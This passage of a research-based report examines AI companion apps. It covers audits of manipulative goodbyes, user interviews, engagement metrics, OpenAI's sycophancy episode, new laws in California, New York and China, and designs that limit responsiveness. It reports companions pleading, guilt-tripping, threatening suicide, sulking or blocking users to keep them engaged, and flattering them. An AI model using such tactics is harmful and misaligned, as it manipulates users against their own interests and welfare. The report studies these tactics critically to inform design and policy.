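The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times for each app and counted replies that used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish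 would lower it to 31%.

The audit does not explain why the apps gave these replies. Companies may have asked for them, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the characters, many of which users wrote, may have been dramatic. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had trained for longer conversations two years earlier, so that kind of training doesn't always produce the most manipulative goodbyes.

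To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column below comes from that experiment.

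| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
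| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, though it added only about 80 seconds on average, and the experiment can't show whether it would still work after a month of nightly chats. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more, so expected enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

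The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept answering out of politeness, and one person, whose companion had grabbed their arm, told it they might be back after eight. A dashboard that counted messages would include all of these replies as engagement.

The risk to the company depends on the tactic. Pleas and physical restraint made people more inclined to stop using the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally responsible. The hint did not significantly increase any of these, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. People were reacting to a single imagined exchange, and even the neutral reply scored 46 for intention to stop, so the figures are useful for comparing replies but don't predict how many customers would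 leave. If real users react similarly, the market will discourage pleas but do little to discourage the hint, which keeps people longest.

### Companions that resist being left

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most also shared parts of their chats. The companions often kept them talking by asking follow-up questions. One man told his companion that he felt better, which could have ended the conversation, but it asked him to say more about the feeling and said it had "all the time for you". When another user was leaving for school, his companion asked to hear about his day that night.

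Some users had more trouble leaving for good. A woman who had decided to delete her app after an exam began to doubt the decision when she said goodbye. When another user wanted to break up, the companion threatened suicide. It was playing a character from a book who had a mental illness, which may explain the threat.

One woman's AI companion would get angry and block her, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more, so this way of responding less probably benefited the company. A pause or an absence can therefore raise engagement metrics too, if the user has to work or pay to end it.

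Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to keep their users. Their interviews are good evidence of what users experienced, but not of what companies intended. The sample was small, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

### How the measuring date decides the release

A test can reject a companion that its users would come to prefer. In a hypothetical example, a company gives a talkative version to 10,000 new users and a quiet version to another 10,000. The talkative version answers at length and always asks another question. The quiet version often asks users what they think and lets the conversation end when they say goodnight.

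Users rate their version every day from 0 to 100. The talkative version starts at 80 but loses 0.4 points a day as the questions become tiresome. The quiet one starts at 70 and gains 0.1 points a day as people get used to it. After t days, the talkative version's lead is

(80 − 0.4t) − (70 + 0.1t) = 10 − 0.5t

The lead disappears after 20 days.

| When the company compares ratings | Talkative | Quiet | Version released |
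|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 80 | 70 | Talkative |
| After 7 days | 77.2 | 70.7 | Talkative |
| After 30 days | 68 | 73 | Quiet |

Waiting 30 days helps only if the company looks at the latest ratings. If it averages the whole month, the talkative version is still ahead by 2.5 points because of its early lead, and stays ahead until day 40.

The example also assumes that everybody keeps rating. If a third of the people with the quiet version delete it in the first week, those who remain will probably like it, and its day-30 rating will look better than it should. To avoid this, the company would have to ask the people who left to rate it too.

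In real ratings, less warm chatbots may never overtake warmer ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions' lead shrank over a month but did not disappear. Chai's data do contain a reversal, but it is between two measures of use. Irvine and colleagues tried three ways of scoring replies and compared each with the same chatbot without scoring.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
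|---|---|---|
| The user will write again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three systems, the one that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back a month later. A company that chose among them by conversation length would have released the worst one for retention. However, none of the three was designed to respond less, and a user who is still using the system on day 30 could be thriving or dependent.

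Long tests are also harder to run, because the same people have to keep the same version throughout. Chai usually began with a comparison of about twelve hours and ran a 30-day test only if a system beat the previous best on conversation length. A companion that responds less would probably not get past the short comparison, even though it might win the 30-day test.

### Other outcomes a company could measure

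OpenAI first responded to the failed update by promising, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A delayed rating can catch advice that feels good at first but turns out badly. Someone who gets help with an angry message to their sister may be delighted that evening and regret it when she replies. But if the user rates the whole week, the company can't easily tell which of two hundred replies caused a low rating. Delayed ratings are therefore better suited to choosing between versions than to training a model reply by reply.

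A company could also ask users, outside the conversation, whether they approve of how it went. For example, it could say, "Last night you said goodbye at 11:00 and stopped at 11:50. Are you glad you stayed?" The answers would help distinguish conversations that users wanted to continue from those that a hint prolonged. Some people would give the answer that sounded sensible, and someone who had become very dependent might sincerely approve of every hour. Even so, asking is better than counting the extra fifty minutes as a success.

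People's answers can't establish what they can do alone, because they may misjudge it, as the students in Turkey did. A company could ask volunteers to go without the companion for a few days and see how they coped with a bad evening or worded a difficult message. Judges who didn't know which version each person had used could compare the messages. This test comes closest to measuring development, but it would be slow, and unsafe for someone who relies on the companion in a crisis. It would also miss much of a companion's value to a housebound person who wants company and doesn't want to practise anything.

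Time with other people matters because a companion can please its users while replacing their friends. Zhao and colleagues found that people met others more when they gave up AI for two weeks, and Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which AI companions took time and energy from some people's human relationships. But counting hours would not distinguish an evening with a friend from an evening with a bully. To count them without relying on users' memories, a company would probably have to track users' location or messages, which few people would want from a companion app.

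Training directly on any of these measures could make it unreliable. A model rewarded when users report coping well might learn to tell them they are coping well. It would be safer to use the measures as a check before release. A company could still train on ratings but hold back a version if, after two months, its users were coping worse alone or seeing less of their friends. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made a similar commitment to block launches over qualitative warnings, even if the A/B tests looked good.

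### Satisfaction as evidence of welfare

Satisfaction still matters. People usually know whether a conversation has comforted them, and an hour of comfort is worth having even if it teaches them nothing. One 20-year-old told Chen and Hiniker that his companion understood his trouble with his family over his autism, and that it was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health. A company would need strong evidence to overrule him for his own good, and many people would call doing so paternalistic.

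Bad ratings may be more informative than good ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. On Chai, 84% of rated replies got the top score of four stars. Training a scoring model to predict four-star replies hardly lengthened conversations, but training it to predict replies with three or more stars lengthened them by about 10%. Avoiding poor replies apparently did more to lengthen conversations than pursuing perfect scores.

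User complaints also helped end the GPT-4o episode. People who had the new model mocked its flattery within days, and one got an encouraging reply to the idea of a "soggy cereal cafe". The complaints drew attention to a problem that the company's metrics hadn't shown, although the most vocal users aren't a representative sample and the people in the A/B test had liked the same model.

OpenAI also defends measuring whether people return. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable for a tool that people use to fix spreadsheets, but less convincing for a companion, because people may also come back out of guilt or because they can't sleep without it. The farewell experiments showed that a companion can keep people talking without making them expect to enjoy it. Satisfaction is therefore better evidence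 of welfare than use is, though it can mislead when a benefit takes effort, as it did with the forced-thinking designs that people liked least.

### Losing users to a more responsive rival

The cost of making a companion AI respond less depends partly on how the company makes money. An app that shows advertisements loses income when people leave sooner. An app with a flat monthly price may save money as long as people keep subscribing, because each reply costs money to generate. Both risk losing users to a product that responds more.

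OpenAI's experience suggests that companies take this danger seriously. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and handled signs of mental distress better. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a line from the New York Times report saying that making the chatbot safer meant "less usage", but the line gives no figure.

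In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was stronger than ever. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by year's end. Users could already choose a friendlier personality.

Two months later, Altman declared a "code red" as Google caught up. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* reports that he asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* adds that he wanted "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A company with these priorities is unlikely to choose slower replies.

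It is much less clear that OpenAI lost users because ChatGPT became colder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that cancelled subscriptions remained a problem. But rivals had also improved, and OpenAI missed its sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business services, where a warm manner probably matters little.

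Some companion users move to apps with fewer limits. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study had used Replika, Nomi and Kindroid, and was drawn to Kindroid because it allowed explicit images that the other two did not. Another wanted to leave Kindroid but went back because its characters looked so alive when they spoke. These choices were about content and realism, so they are only indirect evidence of how users would react to pauses or closing hours. They suggest, though, that a user who dislikes a restriction can easily find an app without it. Someone who left a companion that responded less for one that begged them to stay would probably be worse off.

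A company could probably stop its companions from threatening or pleading with users at little commercial risk, since those tactics put people off. Giving up curiosity hooks would be harder to justify to investors, because the hooks kept people talking without making them noticeably more likely to quit.

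## Designs and rules that limit a companion's responses

A company that makes its companion respond less may lose users to a rival, but a law can impose the same limit on every company. California, New York and China now have laws on companion AIs. Their rules on time mostly require notices during long conversations, which leave the companion as responsive as before. Character.AI has gone much further with its younger users.

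### Limits that companies have introduced

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. The company also introduced an age-checking system and promised teenagers other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

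The ban provides little evidence about companions that respond less, because teenagers went from a companion that answered everything to none. It also did not change the adult product. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company markets Character.AI as "AI that feels alive".

OpenAI's limits are milder. ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, and parents have been able to set quiet hours when a teenager can't use it since September 2025. Quiet hours are similar to designing a companion to "sleep", except that a parent chooses the times.

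Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while caring whether the person has support elsewhere. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section on real-world ties that tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. These instructions concern what a model says, so a model could follow them and still reply instantly throughout the night.

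### What the laws require

| Law | Users covered | Notice during long use | Other limits on the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | For minors, every three hours: take a break, this is not a human | No sexually explicit images for minors |
| New York, Article 47 (in force November 2025) | Everyone | Every three hours: this is not a human | None on its manner or hours |
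| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Under 18 | None | Twelve banned features, including flattery and implied relationships |
| China, Interim Measures (in force July 2026) | Everyone, with extra duties for minors | Every two hours: watch how long you have spent | Must let users leave at once; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general chatbot that people also confide in could well be covered. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

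An earlier version of the law would have limited responsiveness more. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, that version required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. It also required the three-hour reminders for adults. The final law includes neither requirement.

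In September 2026, California passed further laws for children that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

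New York's first AI companion law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025), requires a notice at the start of a conversation, which need not appear more than once a day, and again at least every three hours as the conversation continues. The notice only has to say that the user isn't talking to a human. It needn't suggest stopping, although the governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reproduced, called the requirement a duty to "interrupt extended use". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

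The second New York law comes much closer to regulating how a companion responds. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation with someone under 18. The chatbot may not flatter the user, present opinions as its own or imply that it has a personal relationship with them. It may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It also may not use personal details the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

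Two of these bans could hinder designs meant to help teenagers develop. If a girl asks what to text a friend after a quarrel, a companion that defers might ask whether she feels more hurt or more angry, and a court could treat this as a banned question. "What do you want her to know?" is probably safer. The ban on using old personal details also makes it hard for a companion to help less as a user becomes more capable, because it would have to remember how the user coped before. The companion couldn't ask about a crisis the user described the previous night, since the ban makes no exception for crises.

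The evidence for restricting memory is also weak, since memory made little difference to most results in Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and that this makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. But in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the reminder applies to anyone who uses a companion for that long.

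The Chinese rule on leaving may matter more than the reminder. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation. The rule seems to prohibit the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in several companion apps, and it doesn't restrict users who want to keep talking.

Providers in China are not allowed to make it a goal to replace social contact or create dependence. Two weeks after the rules came into force, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quoted a law school dean, Chen Liang, who expected them to move companies away from maximising engagement. However, a company that trains its companion to get another message from the user could still say that dependence was never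 its goal. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a big company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

### Whether reminders work

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores said that the notices interrupt users' growing attachment to the AI. People know they are talking to an AI, he said, but begin to react as if it were human.

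Users' accounts give some reason to doubt that reminders that a companion isn't human help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who called the companion "an AI, a program, a machine" and still worried about what would happen to her if they stopped talking. Another reminder would hardly have helped this person. A notice could even backfire, for example by telling a lonely person in the middle of a painful conversation that nobody was there, though this is speculation.

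Reminders about time have better support, but it comes from research on other technology. *Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a combined analysis in which timers and similar tools had small to medium effects on the time people spent on distracting technology. It also cites a study in which dashboards and pop-ups made people more aware of their screen use but often didn't make them feel in control of it. Leaving a companion may be harder than stopping a video, because it can involve saying goodbye.

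Three hours is also a long time to wait for the first reminder. Even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged well under an hour a day. Neither American law would require a reminder in the middle of a conversation that ran from 10 p.m. to 12:45 a.m. A reminder after 45 minutes would reach more people but also irritate more of them. It would probably work better if the companion also stopped asking questions at that point, since users are unlikely to take a break when it has just asked them, "And then what did he say?"

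### When companions changed or disappeared

The clearest warnings about making companions less responsive come from companions that changed suddenly. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) recounts that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The app still answered them, so the distress came from a change in how their companions behaved. When another app, Soulmate, closed some months later, users held digital funerals. Some saw the closure as a breakup or a death, and others as the end of an outdated product.

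Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied such endings by searching more than 300,000 posts from five Reddit communities and closely reading about 800. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. When an update changed the companion's manner, they believed the real one was still there, trapped behind the new restrictions. They fed old conversations into other models to bring it back, and one described being unable to stop this "cyclical sequence of pain".

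People who had ended the relationship themselves more often wrote as if it was over. One had made rules against returning to the chat, sending one last message or looking for a replacement. Another said the companion had given them the confidence to come out as transgender and that they now wanted to live offline.

This suggests that choosing an ending makes it easier to accept, but the evidence is limited. People who decide to leave may already be more ready to leave, and those who lose a companion without much distress have little reason to post about it. The paper is also inconsistent, because its summary table lists repeated attempts to fix things as a common response even to endings that users chose. People who chose to leave could still grieve. A married man who deleted the app because he was spending too much time in its imaginary world wrote that he felt "empty".

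Character.AI handled its ban more carefully than Replika handled its update. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the company announced the ban in the app, on its blog and on Reddit and Discord. It reduced the permitted hours before the ban took effect and gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health services. Even so, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users called the ban "absolute hell". A bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was worried enough about self-harm to ask the state for a public service announcement.

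This doesn't show how much the notice helped, because no comparable group of teenagers lost access overnight. Still, advance notice is easy to give, and it tells users whether a change is permanent, which the people trying to rescue their companions did not know. China's rules require providers to announce a shutdown in advance where they can. A gradual change needs an announcement too, because a user whose companion became slightly cooler every week without explanation might conclude that it was broken or had lost interest.

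Some designs plan from the start for the relationship to end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch a companion in the form of a cloud, which tells the user that their time together has a beginning, a middle and an end. The cloud proposes parting after the user has, for example, contacted a friend despite feeling anxious. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* mentions the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some that had been well cared for found a partner and moved away. That may be a kinder ending for a toy, but an adult's companion that claimed to have met someone else would be pretending to have a life of its own, and could hurt its user more than a plain notice that the relationship was ending.

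### A message at one in the morning

Suppose a man writes to his companion AI at one in the morning: "My brother says I've never done anything for Mum. I'm too angry to sleep. What do I text him?"

An ordinary companion might answer, "I'm so sorry, that must have really hurt. You've obviously done so much for your mum, and it wasn't fair of him to say that. How about 'What you said tonight was cruel, and I need an apology'? I can make it softer if you like. Has he always treated you this way? I'm here for as long as you need."

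This reply is kind and quick, and the man might rate it highly. But the companion has taken his side after hearing three sentences, written an angry text he could send at once, and asked a question that leads him from one quarrel to a lifetime of grievances.

A companion that responded less could still answer immediately: "That's a painful thing to hear from your brother. What do you most want him to understand?" The app would show a line under the message, such as "Take your time. This chat is open until 1:30." The companion would not write again until the man replied.

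Perhaps he takes ten minutes to answer that he drove their mother to every hospital appointment last year and his brother never noticed. The companion could reply: "That sounds like the thing to tell him. Your words are saved here, so you can read them again in the morning before you send anything. This chat closes at 1:30, the time you chose for weeknights, and opens again at seven. If you feel unsafe before then, you can write here and you'll get an answer straight away."

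The man has done most of the work on his message and has a reason not to send it while furious. If he had said he didn't know what he wanted his brother to understand, the companion should have offered a rough draft. The separate parts of this design have some support, but the whole is untested. The man may also dislike the design, lie awake and ask another chatbot for the angry text.

He might also feel abandoned when the companion goes quiet, because he has just quarrelled with his brother and now the chat is closing too. The design tries to prevent this by having the companion answer him first, make clear that he can write whenever he likes, and tell him when the chat will close and reopen. An explanation won't stop him from feeling lonely once the app is closed, so he should also be able to ask for another ten minutes without giving a reason.

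### When the user is a child or in danger

A young child at play needs something different. Suppose a five-year-old tells her talking toy rabbit that Bear has been mean to Duck. A toy that responds too much would explain why Bear did it, make him apologise and suggest a picnic. One designed to respond less could say "Oh no! What happened?" and then stay quiet while she acted out both parts, until she spoke to it again.

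A message about reopening at seven would mean little to her. A parent should decide when the game ends, and the toy should stop the first time anyone tells it to. If the girl says that the fight was really between her parents and that she is frightened, the toy should drop the game and encourage her to find a grown-up she feels safe with, rather than keep her talking.

New York's new law may make even a well-designed rabbit hard to sell. It forbids a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is a fictional character that is alive or has human emotions, and it makes no exception for pretend play. The rabbit could probably still ask "What happened?", but it might not be allowed to say it was sad about Duck.

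If the man had added that he no longer wanted to be alive, the companion should set the quarrel aside and ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and whether he is safe now. It should give him the number of a crisis line, encourage him to contact someone who could be with him, and keep answering while he does so. It should not pause for effect, hand the problem back to him, or close at half past one.

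The laws require part of this. California's and New York's laws require companies to direct users to crisis services, which a company could do with a single message. China's rules go further, requiring the provider to intervene when a user's life is clearly at risk and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That could save a life, but it could also stop people from confiding in the companion, and in this example the emergency contact might be the brother.

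A companion that closes for set hours but makes an exception for crises must still accept messages and check them, or it can't detect that someone is in danger. It will sometimes miss a crisis, since a desperate person may write only "sorry, never mind". When the signs are unclear, the companion should respond, because an unnecessary half-hour of conversation does much less harm than leaving someone alone in danger.

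Lonely users might learn that their companion stays available only if they express despair. Someone who wanted company at two in the morning might then exaggerate how bad they felt, or dwell on their worst thoughts, to get an answer. The option to ask for ten more minutes also reduces this risk, since it lets people get company without a crisis.

### Replies that come unpredictably

Psychologists have long known that people and animals may keep repeating an action for longer after the rewards stop if those rewards came unpredictably, as they do from slot machines. A companion that answered sometimes in a second and sometimes after an hour could make its user keep checking for a reply, even if it sent fewer messages.

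Reliability can strengthen attachment as well. Hwang and colleagues point out that, in attachment theory, people become attached to partners who seem safe and dependable, and that companions are available at all hours and never seem annoyed. Users may therefore grow more attached to a reliable companion, though they may also find it harder to stop checking an erratic one. None of the companion trials described so far compared regular with irregular availability, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

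Any limit should be regular and easy to understand. If an app always closes from half past one until seven, its user has no reason to check at three. Random delays would give the user a reason to check, as would a companion that sulks before becoming affectionate again. Surprise messages such as "I was just thinking about you" would do the same, and may be the most likely form of unpredictable reward in current products. An app that varied the length of its silences by hours, even for good reasons, would be much riskier than one that varied it by seconds, as Jiang and colleagues' chatbot did.

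### Fixed limits and limits the user chooses

Adults can object that how late they talk to a machine is their own business. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of someone who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit smoking, so giving them the cigarette satisfies one wish and works against the other. Similarly, a man who wants to keep chatting at 1:30 a.m. may have decided at lunchtime that he wanted to sleep more. If he chose the time when the app stops responding, it is enforcing his decision, not the company's view of what is good for him.

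| Kind of limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | The user can't cancel it in a weak moment | It treats a night-shift nurse like someone who should be asleep |
| Chosen by the user, who can cancel it at any time | It fits the user's own life and goals | The user can cancel it just when it is most needed |
| Chosen by the user, with changes taking effect the next day | It holds for the night | It may hold on a bad night that the user didn't foresee |

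The third kind seems best for adults who want help keeping to a limit, if it includes extra minutes and the crisis exception. The evidence for it is indirect. Timers have had only modest effects on people's use of other technology, perhaps partly because they are easy to dismiss, and the Reddit posts are weak evidence that people cope better with endings they chose.

Whether users choose a closing time also depends on how the company presents the option. A company that earns more from longer use could put the setting in a menu where few people would find it. It could instead ask new users after a week, when they know how they use the companion but may not yet depend on it, whether they would like a closing time. Under SB 243, the break reminder for minors is on by default. A legislature could require companies to offer adults a closing time as prominently, without forcing anyone to accept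 it.

The case for fixed limits is stronger for children, because adults already set their bedtimes and a five-year-old can't weigh having fun now against having friends next year. A 17-year-old is closer to an adult. Character.AI's ban applied equally to both, while China's rules require parental consent only for children under 14 and also require settings suited to different ages.

The hardest objection concerns people who have no one else. The respondent to the Elon University survey who was isolated by poor health would gain little from a compulsory closing time, because they have no friends to call instead and a list of forums is a poor substitute for a companion they know. Such users should be able to refuse closing hours altogether. If a company wants to encourage them to see other people, it should help them find some before it limits their time with the companion.

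Other limits would take less away from these users. A companion can still be available at three in the morning if it lets them leave without an argument, stops sending surprise messages and never claims to be hurt by their absence. Even these changes could upset someone used to the old behavior, as Replika's users were upset when their companions turned cold. A company could therefore introduce the changes first for new users, who wouldn't miss an earlier version, and let existing users decide when to switch.
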